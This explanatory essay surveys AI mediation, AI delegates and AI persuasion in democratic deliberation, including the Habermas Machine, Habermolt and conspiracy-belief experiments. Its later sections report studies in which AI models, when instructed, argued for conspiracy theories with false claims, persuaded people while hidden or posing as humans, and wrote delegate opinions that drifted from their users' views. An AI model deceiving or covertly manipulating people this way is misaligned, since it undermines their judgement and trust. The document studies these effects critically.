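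### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A mediator needs residents who will write down what they think, read a draft and come back to criticise it. The best-studied example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and tested with 5,734 people in the UK. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works like a human mediator who meets each side privately before making a proposal, so participants never talk to one another. They usually worked in groups of five and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

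1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, judging by the opinion that person wrote.
4. The software uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election, which decides the statements that participants see.
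5. Participants rank these statements themselves, and a real election picks the winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and participants rank those too.
7. Participants choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

All these elections use the Schulze method, according to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. A candidate who beats each of the others head to head wins. If no candidate does, the method compares chains of victories (A beats B, B beats C) and elects the candidate with the strongest chains.

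Comparing candidates head to head suits a language model, which may write several versions of the same idea. Suppose four of seven residents want a shorter bypass, three want no bypass, and the candidates include two wordings of the shorter bypass. If residents could vote only for their favourite, each wording might get two votes and lose to the three votes for no bypass. In a head-to-head comparison, either wording beats no bypass by four votes to three, so one of them wins.

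### What the Habermas Machine achieved

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues picked one member of each of 75 six-person groups to mediate, and gave them some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The lead is modest and the human mediators were amateurs, so a host can't assume that the machine would beat a professional facilitator.

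Participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft 64 to 68 percent of the time. Because they might have liked it only for the extra work they had put into it by then, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements came from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

The discussions also changed some people's positions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group on one side minus the share on the other, so a group of five split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. It did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, views converged to a similar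 degree when the human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI. In 60 percent of rounds, participants said their view had not changed.

A machine built to win approval might ignore the minority, so the researchers measured how much weight its drafts gave to minority opinions. They converted each text into numbers and located it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, 29 percent of participants were in the minority, and the first drafts gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

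Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, demographically representative of the UK. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, the share who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, while opinion on Brexit did not move. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and the machine does not check facts. If every resident on the town forum believes the same wrong lorry count, the machine may well include it in a statement they all endorse.

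### Endorsing a text without talking to anyone

Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that endorsement doesn't show that people deliberated together. He imagines citizens in separate pods, each dealing only with the machine, and denies that this is deliberation. He thinks friction between people helps them understand the values behind a disagreement. The researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents, so he thinks the machine may produce only an illusion of consensus.

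The shift in people's positions is some evidence that they did more than approve a vague text, but it doesn't show that they understood each other's reasons any better. A survey that measured the Deliberative Reason Index before and after the process would test that more directly.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants write only twice and evaluate only twice, always alone, so they never have to answer one another's objections. He also thinks the design overvalues agreement, because the process cannot end with the finding that two positions are irreconcilable. On his reading, the machine's designers misunderstood Habermas, who wanted people to be open to agreement when they argue but did not think they must reach it, and even called consensus "unattainable".

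Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". This is possible, but they trained the machine to maximise endorsement, so a host who wants the statement to record disagreements should ask for that explicitly.

The machine may instead propose an idea that none of the participants suggested. According to the LessWrong explainer, it did so in a session on compulsory voting, where its winning statement said that the government should find ways to raise turnout without coercion. Four of the five participants ended up opposing fines for people who don't vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

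Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, would rather have AI find agreement among statements people wrote than write new ones, which they think risks replacing human deliberation. But a good human mediator also suggests compromises, and participants could criticise the AI's suggestions and vote against them. The host's main duty is to tell residents which ideas came from the machine.

Some residents may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They had not seen any AI-written statements, so experience might change their minds. For now, a mediated statement about the bypass may leave out the views of the people who trust AI least.

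### Mediating for a whole town

Tessler, Evans and colleagues turn to larger groups in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They start from what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want as many people as possible to take part, each person's voice to count equally, and people to think carefully about the issue, but existing methods achieve at most two of these aims. A mass vote includes everyone equally but does not require much thought. An online forum is open to all and allows discussion, but organised groups can dominate it. A deliberative poll gives participants an equal voice and time to think but is hard to expand.

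AI mediation could ease the trade-off because a model can read a thousand opinions and give each author the same weight in a simulated election. Equal weight is fair only if the model predicts everyone's preferences equally well, and it may do worse for people who write in non-standard English. A statement that a thousand people can endorse may also have little content, and it would be hard to check against what they wrote.

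The 2026 paper therefore suggests working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then merge these statements in groups of ten, and merge the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. This is still a proposal, and it has an obvious weakness. If one person at each table objects to losing the meadow, the machine might leave the objection out of every table's statement because only one person there raised it, even though 100 residents share it.

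A host could look for these failures in several ways:

- Trace each sentence of the statement to the residents' opinions, and label anything untraceable as the mediator's suggestion.
- Publish the remaining objections beside the statement, with the number of residents who hold each one.
- Run the mediator again with the opinions in a different order. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which models' summaries under-represented minorities and changed with the order of the input.
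- Ask residents to give the best argument for the other side. If they can't, they have probably endorsed the text without learning much from one another.

The host should also be wary of replacing a purpose-built mediator with an ordinary chatbot. In the 2024 study, the small model that DeepMind had trained on people's rankings predicted such rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model. Today's models may do better, but the host would have to test them.

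### How a Habermolt delegate takes part

Mediation is no help to a resident who has no time to write an opinion and return to criticise a draft. She might send a delegate, which needs an accurate record of her views and her permission to speak. She also has to check on it from time to time. Habermolt, a public website that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT*, shows how this works in practice:

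1. The agent interviews its user and stores what it considers worth keeping in a text file, its memory of her.
2. The user sets how often the agent wakes up. Each time, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about her views. She can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews her on the topic.
3. The agent writes an opinion on her behalf. It can read the other agents' opinions and add a proposed group statement if it thinks an important position is missing.
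4. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. If a new statement arrives later, the platform puts it in the middle of each existing agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders.
5. The user can edit the agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her the action that another AI model considers most likely to have misrepresented her.

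By late May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations and had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions. A user need not know about most of the discussions her agent has joined. This lets her have a say in far more decisions than she could follow herself, but she may miss the agent's mistakes.

### Whether delegates speak for their users

Low and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully the agents represented people, so they looked at how varied the opinions were. They converted each opinion into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the opinions in the same discussion were. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions in one discussion opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

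Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. Agents that users ran on their own software, probably with a wider range of models, were just as uniform, at 0.747. Agents with longer memories had slightly more similar opinions. Nearly all the agents in the extreme case had what the researchers call a substantial memory, but the threshold for that was only 200 characters, about two or three sentences. An agent with so little information about its user could hardly represent that person's views on technical safety governance, and perhaps should not have joined.

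The comparison is limited because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, against 766 from memory, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. A host could test the agents more directly by showing a resident five unsigned opinions about the bypass and asking which one her delegate wrote. If residents choose correctly only about a fifth of the time, as they would by guessing, the delegates' opinions aren't recognizably personal.

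Even accurate delegates may agree on something too vague to use. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using opinions from ten discussions. Two AI judges rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. "Mill Street deserves relief" would score near the bottom, while a lorry ban with a date and someone to enforce it would score much higher. The judges also estimated whether each agent's user would find the statement more representative than a plain summary by a single model.

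| How the statement was produced | More representative than the plain summary (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionable, 1 to 5 (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote and ranked statements (Schulze) | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model wrote it, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers must trade representativeness against actionability. This trade-off is plausible, since each added detail can give someone a reason to object, but its size is much less certain. Specific statements lost most of their representativeness according to the GPT judge but very little according to the Claude judge, and neither judge was one of the users. A host could let delegates agree on a general statement, have a model make it specific, and then ask the residents themselves whether they still accept it.

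Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Habermolt has no way to distinguish them from users who never looked. A correction usually updated the agent's memory and so affected what the agent wrote later. It did not change what the agent had already said in similar discussions, so users of busier agents have more old mistakes to find. The platform does not record whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind. A host could ask her which it is, and list every earlier post that relied on the same part of the agent's memory.

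### Pluralistic agents and unequal influence

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago ran a larger test of delegates (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities on AI safety topics such as privacy. Each person tried three processes. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget itself.

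On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6 on average, having a delegate 6.9 and the single model 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 percent figure comes from the questionnaire after each process. The same calculation gives about 58 percent for participants' direct comparison of the three processes and 40 percent for their ratings during the processes.

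Participants generally said that their agents had represented them accurately. But "direct participation" in this study meant arguing with AI agents, and one participant found it hard to keep up. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans.

Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues had run thousands of discussions in which the agents represented fictional people. In the first 1,000, the agents wrote policy statements and agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its fictional user wanted:

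*match = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets*

Suppose a resident wants to split a traffic budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four projects, and the group gives each 25 percent. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the match is 80.

In 5,947 such discussions, agents had more influence if their users told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Exaggerating the amounts worked less well than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had less. These advantages are unrelated to the quality of a resident's reasons. A host could limit them by giving everyone the same model, capping the length of posts and randomizing the speaking order. It is harder to stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn, and participants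 whose agents were less cooperative liked having a delegate more. One participant with a more accommodating agent wrote that it "was steamrolled".

Delegates can also work with a mediator. Anthis and colleagues had a separate agent draft the policy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a system in which agents stand in for one party's lawmakers. A mediator drafts a joint statement, and the agents tell it what to keep, add or correct. This saves time, but the agents' approval is poor evidence that the statement is right, because a delegate that has misunderstood its lawmaker will check the draft against the same misunderstanding.

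### Simulated residents

A host could go further and simulate the whole discussion with invented residents. This can be useful for training facilitators or finding arguments that a consultation document has missed, but it can't show what a particular resident thinks. Low and colleagues add that the people a simulation imitates can't see or correct what it attributes to them.

A simulation can't replace a poll either. Jang and colleagues' agents failed to reproduce the opinions of a Korean citizens' panel, so the host should never report that "62 percent of simulated residents" supported the bypass.

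### Whether residents should delegate at all

Low and colleagues argue for delegation because people have limited time. Any process that requires residents to read, write and return will exclude many of them, however efficient the mediator is. A nurse who works nights may have strong views about the bypass but never attend a meeting. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could take part in technical discussions that people would need training to join, or see confidential information that a company or government can't share with the public. But a user who can't see that information can't fully check what her agent did with it.

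Enríquez and colleagues think AI should make it easier to take part without replacing people's judgement. It can translate, simplify a planning document or help someone put an argument into words. In one experiment they cite, a chatbot asked people to explain the reasons for their views without offering any of its own, and the participants' positions became less extreme. On this view, people benefit from deliberation by taking part in it. If an agent negotiates a compromise without its user's involvement, she learns nothing about her neighbours' reasons and may see no reason to accept the outcome.

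They also cite experiments in which people could delegate their votes to others. Groups did worse this way than when everyone voted or when people could abstain, partly because participants found it hard to judge who would make a good delegate. An AI delegate at least works for one person and starts from that person's views. But the small number of corrections on Habermolt suggests that people may not supervise AI delegates closely.

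Other evidence is more favourable to delegation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a game in which a group had to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when players acted through agents they had chosen or programmed, yet most players said they would rather play themselves. The review suggests they may have felt this way because some players gained much more than others. A town that used delegates could likewise get a better decision and still leave residents dissatisfied.

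Whether a delegate helps depends largely on what the resident would do without one. If she would otherwise say nothing, even a rough account of her concerns may tell the council something new. But if she would have written two sentences herself, replacing them with a polished page from her agent is probably a loss, especially if the page resembles everyone else's. People with the least time for meetings are likely to have the least time to correct an agent, so delegation may work worst for those it is meant to include.

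The topic interview can combine the two approaches. It produced the most varied opinions on Habermolt, and it makes the resident think about the question before anyone speaks for her. For the bypass, a host could offer every resident a ten-minute interview in her own language, by phone if she prefers. An agent would draft a comment from her answers, and she would edit and approve it before it appeared under her name. The mediator would work only from approved comments.

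A resident who skips the interview could still have a delegate ask the council questions for her. The forum would mark the delegate's posts as unconfirmed and leave them out of any count of support, regardless of how much authority the council gives the final statement.

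## Judging whether an agent's influence respects epistemic autonomy

Suppose a resident believes that the council has secretly sold the meadow to a developer and that the consultation on the bypass is a sham. She talks to an AI agent for 15 minutes. It makes 26 factual claims about the land register, planning law and council minutes, and by the end she thinks there was probably no sale. She is right, but she hasn't checked any of the claims. Whether the agent respected her epistemic autonomy depends on what we mean by epistemic autonomy.

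### Three accounts of epistemic autonomy

In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant told readers to have the courage to use their own understanding, and mocked people who relied on a book to understand for them. If autonomy means thinking for oneself, the resident has mostly swapped one thing she had heard for another, and would have done better to look up the meadow in the land register. But hardly anyone could live by this standard. As the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker pointed out in 2006, someone who took nobody's word for anything would know very little.

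On another account, a person's belief is her own if good reasons would change it and bad ones would not, wherever those reasons came from. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) takes a similar view, accepting that many outside influences can change people's views without undermining their autonomy, and treating philosophical discussion as the model for such influence. The resident meets this standard if the register entry convinced her, but not if the agent's fluency did. The transcript can't show which it was. To find out, we would need to know what she would have concluded if the agent had argued just as fluently that the sale was real.

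Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) allows more trust. On her view, a person can govern her own mind and still believe something on another's authority, provided she has conscientiously judged that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out alone. Whether the agent's influence respects the resident's autonomy then depends on her grounds for trusting this particular agent. She has some grounds if the town library runs it and publishes its mistakes, but her trust is misplaced if the developer runs it under the name Town Helper, even if it wrote exactly the same words.

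### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

Researchers have studied thousands of conversations like hers. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence they had given for it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because influential theories held that such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence. According to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the chatbot was told to "very effectively persuade" people, and a check of a sample of its arguments found 99 percent to be true. But the participants thought the AI system was neutral, because the researchers had told them so.

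Later experiments found the effect again, though its size varied. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tested it on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.1 points out of 100 and rose by 0.8 in a control group, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. The two original experiments had found 0.79 and 1.15. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that conversations also reduced belief immediately after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. In the days after the attack on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, so for some theories the best-supported view may have been that it was too early to tell.

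Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why such conversations work by changing one feature at a time. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points. When they told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. No other change in that experiment, including presenting the exchange as a debate, made a detectable difference.

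Most of the effect disappeared along with the evidence, which shows that participants responded to things that looked like evidence. They seem to have been responding to reasons, but to find out whether participants could tell good evidence from bad, researchers also had to have an AI argue for the conspiracy theories.

### The same method in the service of falsehood

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI that was allowed to lie argued for or against it. Afterwards, the AI corrected any false claims it had made.

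| Version of the AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about as persuasive arguing for a conspiracy theory as against it, which fits the earlier finding that inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as slightly stronger, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute this to people being unable to "audit veracity mid-conversation".

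The instruction to be accurate helped partly because GPT-4o then sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly did the same without being told to, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed the instruction to mislead. But accuracy alone doesn't protect people enough, because true claims can mislead by omission. In the first experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theory by 10.7 points.

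### Helped or overruled

The resident with the meadow theory therefore came to believe the truth through a process that could have moved her about as far away from it, and the operator chose the direction. On the account that requires responsiveness to reasons, this is a serious defect, because her own reasoning did too little to distinguish truth from falsehood.

"Overruled" is still too strong, because she could have said no. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 23 percent of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side, while most of the others still believed their theory, though often with less confidence. The resident also may not have checked anything before she came to believe in the secret sale. If she picked up that belief from a video, the conversation took away little independence that she had been exercising.

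The participants also responded to the truth. In the first experiment in which the AI promoted conspiracy theories, belief fell by 19.2 points after the AI corrected its false claims, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. Shifts of 40 points or more were also more common when the AI argued against a theory (16 percent of participants) than when it argued for one (7 percent). People can evidently make good use of the other side's case, but only if someone presents it to them.

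The agent is probably best described as having helped the resident to a truer belief that she holds largely on trust. She could make the belief more fully her own by checking the agent's claims, but 26 are too many. At three minutes each, they would take 78 minutes to check, and the conversation lasted only fifteen. An operator could have the agent make fewer claims, and it may lose only a little persuasiveness. In *Just the Facts*, a version of the AI that used about half as many words and made about 18 claims did no worse, although the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. In the second experiment, a single message written for the individual kept an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect.

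An agent could also ask questions instead of supplying answers. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that prompted people to reflect on the uncertainties in their conspiracy theories, after which they believed them less strongly. This comes closer to Kant's ideal, though whoever chooses which beliefs the agent questions still steers people's opinions.

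### Four tests of respectful influence

To examine an agent, a host can ask whether a resident could restate the agent's reasons, check them, resist them and learn who chose the agent's position. The host doesn't need to choose among the accounts of autonomy to do this.

The host could test whether she can restate them by asking her a day later for the main reason she changed her mind, the best objection to that reason, and a fact that would change her mind back. *Just the Facts* included a weaker test, in which participants were asked right after the conversation to explain in a sentence or two what had persuaded them. Most of those whose views had shifted mentioned facts and logic. But someone can write that the facts were convincing without being able to repeat one the next day.

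A resident can check an agent's claims only if she can open its sources and the claims are few enough to check in the time she has. She must also want to check, and a friendly agent may weaken that wish. According to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State researchers found that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Verification tools made users more sceptical. Adding sources and caveats has drawbacks, however. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that users may find the extra context pedantic, and that evaluating an AI's complex reasoning can put an undue burden on them. For the bypass, a link to the opponents' strongest post may help more than twenty footnotes, because it can reveal what the agent left out.

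Warnings designed to improve AI literacy cut political persuasion by 48 percent in two experiments with 3,208 people, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Warnings don't always work, as the experiments with biased writing assistants showed, and they could make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. The host should therefore give residents one sound and one faulty argument from the agent and check whether they reject the faulty one more often.

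Who chose the position matters because people often feel used when they discover a hidden influence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) quotes Susser and colleagues' observation that "when we learn we have been manipulated we feel played". The 2024 conspiracy experiment fails this test because participants didn't know that the AI had instructions to change their minds. The secrecy may not have been necessary, since when *Just the Facts* told people about the aim beforehand, belief fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference that could easily be chance.

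An operator may persuade people more effectively by hiding that the speaker is an AI. Ballot and colleagues told some participants that they were debating a person, and these participants' belief fell nearly twice as far as that of people who knew they were talking to an AI. The misled participants also felt less threat to their freedom. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no such difference for conspiracy theories in general, so the difference may be specific to health or reflect growing wariness of AI.

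Here is how the tests might apply to three agents that discuss the bypass:

| Could the resident... | Adviser she consults | Open advocate for the bypass | Stealth persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| restate the reasons? | Yes, if it explains the options she rejects as well | Yes, if it concentrates on its best few arguments | Often not, because she may not have noticed an argument |
| check them? | Yes, if it links to its sources | Yes, if she can also find the opponents' case | Only by luck, since she sees nothing that needs checking |
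| resist them? | Partly, because she came to it for guidance | Yes, if she expects one side and can end the conversation | Hardly, since she doesn't know its aim |
| learn who chose the position? | Yes, if it names its operator and any instructions to favour a side | Yes, if it names the campaign at the start | No |

An undisclosed instruction to favour the bypass would make the adviser a stealth persuader, because people are less guarded with an adviser than with a campaigner. Stealth persuasion had weak effects in the eight-week experiment, but trying to get around someone's judgement is disrespectful even if it fails.

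The open advocate can pass every test while trying hard to win. Enríquez and colleagues would set a stricter standard, that AI supporting democratic discussion should not apply pressure towards particular conclusions. This is a good rule for a mediator or an adviser, but applying it to every agent would ban behaviour that people accept from human canvassers, whose aims are clear to their listeners.

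### Dependence over time

A resident might pass all four tests after every conversation and still, after a year of asking the agent about everything, struggle to form an opinion without it. Mark Coeckelbergh's work on epistemic agency, by which he means people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs, is useful here because it covers both single acts of persuasion and the conditions under which people think.

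*AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) adapts an example about Claire, who grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior. She later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. She is free to drop the belief, but AI could make that harder in three ways. Somebody may use it to target her with propaganda. Algorithms may show her only people who agree with her. Or a system may show her a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, which she takes as confirmation without asking what causes it. Coeckelbergh compares this to nudging, as when a supermarket displays certain products prominently but leaves customers free to buy others.

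An agent could do the same to a resident without any plan to mislead her. If it keeps reporting that towns with bypasses have fewer accidents, she may never ask whether those towns were safer to begin with. Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, adds that people surrounded by convincing fakes may stop trusting their own ability to tell what is true and leave that judgment to machines and those who control them.

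These are conceptual arguments, mostly about social media and search, and Coeckelbergh acknowledges that researchers dispute how common closed bubbles of opinion are. The conspiracy experiments also show that AI can make it easier to revise a belief. In *Just the Facts*, even people who said most or all of those close to them shared their theory lowered their belief by 7.3 points more than a control group did. An agent might be the first to give Claire a patient reply to what her family says.

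There is less direct evidence on whether reliance weakens people's reasoning than there is on persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) explains that the two need separate measures because persuasion is a change of attitude, while reliance shows in what people do, such as following an AI's advice over an expert's. In one of the clearest experiments, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that Turkish high school students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower in a later exam without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Political judgement differs from school mathematics, but the result suggests that it matters whether an agent does people's thinking for them or prompts them to think.

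Trust in AI may also grow when it shouldn't. In the first experiment that promoted conspiracy theories, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the AI had just tried to mislead, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of a theory. But people who used AI often were harder to move in either direction than people who rarely used it. Using AI may make people more cautious, or independent-minded people may use AI more. We can't tell which from these experiments, because they didn't assign how much people used AI beforehand.

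The evidence conflicts on whether AI narrows the range of views. Delegates on Habermolt tended to sound alike, while the labelled bot that Vuk and colleagues tested brought more arguments into a discussion. In *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert summarise a 2025 Oxford symposium where participants worried about personalised news and distorted pictures of public opinion, but they call the evidence of actual effects "limited and mixed". A town could collect its own evidence by having the host ask a random sample of residents, every few months, to write down their reasons for and against the bypass without help. The host could then compare how many different reasons regular users of the agent give with how many everyone else gives.

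### Experts, parties and newspapers

One reply is that relying on an AI agent should be compatible with epistemic autonomy if relying on other sources is. People have never checked most of what they believe. They rely on doctors for diagnoses, parties for a view of the budget and newspapers for nearly everything that happens outside their neighbourhood.

The analogy holds for the need for trust. A newspaper reader cannot check 26 claims either, and nobody thinks the editor has overridden her judgment. It also holds for open advocates. A labelled agent that argues for a campaign resembles a party leaflet, because a resident knows which side each is on and can discount what it says.

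The comparison between AI agents and clinicians is weaker on the grounds for trust. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that patients can legitimately trust clinicians because of their training, experience and knowledge. With AI, something that merely looks like an explanation may create trust, even when its content is random and unrelated to the answer. A doctor can also impress patients with jargon, but she needed a qualification to get the job and can lose her licence. An agent on a town forum may not have passed any test of its knowledge of planning law.

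A newspaper also prints the same article for all its readers. If it gets the lorry figures wrong, an opponent of the bypass can spot the mistake and write to the editor, which helps readers who know nothing about traffic. An agent may privately give each of five hundred residents a different argument, so a false claim may reach only people who can't tell it is false. The host could restore some of this protection by publishing the agent's factual claims, with residents' names and messages removed, so that people who know the subject can correct them.

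## Keeping the public in control of AI voices

Publishing an agent's claims lets people who know the subject correct them. Suppose that for several years they find almost nothing to correct, and the agent forecasts traffic, costs and flood risk for dozens of towns better than the councils, their consultants and the residents do. Someone may then ask why a town should vote on its bypass instead of doing what the agent recommends.

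### The case for deferring to a better judge

Philosophers call rule by those who know best epistocracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* breaks the argument for it into steps:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If such answers exist, the people who know them should rule.
4. Therefore, the elite should rule.

An AI system could take the elite's place. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) finds good reasons to think that some systems already count as authorities in particular fields, because they are more reliable than their users and better placed to know the answers. It examines a strong form of deference, based on Zagzebski's work, in which the authority's answer replaces the user's reasons instead of adding to them.

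This kind of deference can give a person more correct answers. Suppose a resident and an agent answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about roads. She gets 70 right, the agent gets 90 right, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 34 questions, and the agent is right on 27 of those, or 79 percent. Unless she can identify the other 7, she will get the most answers right by always accepting the agent's.

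The example works only because someone can check the answers. A town can check a traffic forecast once the road is open, but it has no such way to check whether quiet on Mill Street is worth more than the meadow. An agent's success at persuading people can't replace a record of correct answers. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But this doesn't show that the positions the AI argued were right, because the human debaters had picked them expecting to argue them persuasively.

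### Why knowing better does not make someone the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them, but he denies that knowing more gives those people authority. By authority he means the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and he calls inferring this power from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

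Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund thinks the justification for that authority must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, which excludes, for example, the view that one race has a right to rule others. Qualified views need not be true. Even if the pope knew God's will, that alone would not justify a state in forcing Catholic doctrine on atheists, because they can reasonably doubt that he knows it.

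Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters as well as their fairness. If only fairness mattered, a town could toss a coin over the bypass, since all residents would equally have no influence on the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convict just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, and the verdict binds him partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. In the same way, a democratic law can bind people who correctly think it is mistaken. An agent that helped residents find errors in the traffic study could therefore strengthen the authority of their vote without having any authority itself.

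His reply is weaker on questions of fact than on questions of value. If the agent had published its forecasts for ten years and independent engineers had checked them, a resident who rejected them all would look unreasonable. But she could still reasonably reject how it weighs quiet against jobs. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund conceded that "What makes you boss?" can have a satisfactory answer (*On Bosses*, Cato Unbound, 2006).

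Jason Brennan thinks that the charge of fallacy misses his argument. He claims that people have a right not to be ruled by the incompetent, not that expertise is a "sufficient reason for one person to hold power over others", a phrase quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he concludes that universal suffrage violates this right and that epistocracy violates Estlund's requirement of acceptability. He considers a restricted vote less unjust, and probably better in its consequences, though he admits that we don't know this for sure.

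Even if Brennan is right about people, his principle sets a minimum standard of competence, so it doesn't put an AI system in charge. A patient has a right to a competent surgeon but not to the best one in the world. Similarly, residents who are competent enough to decide about a road would still qualify to do so even if an AI system were a better judge.

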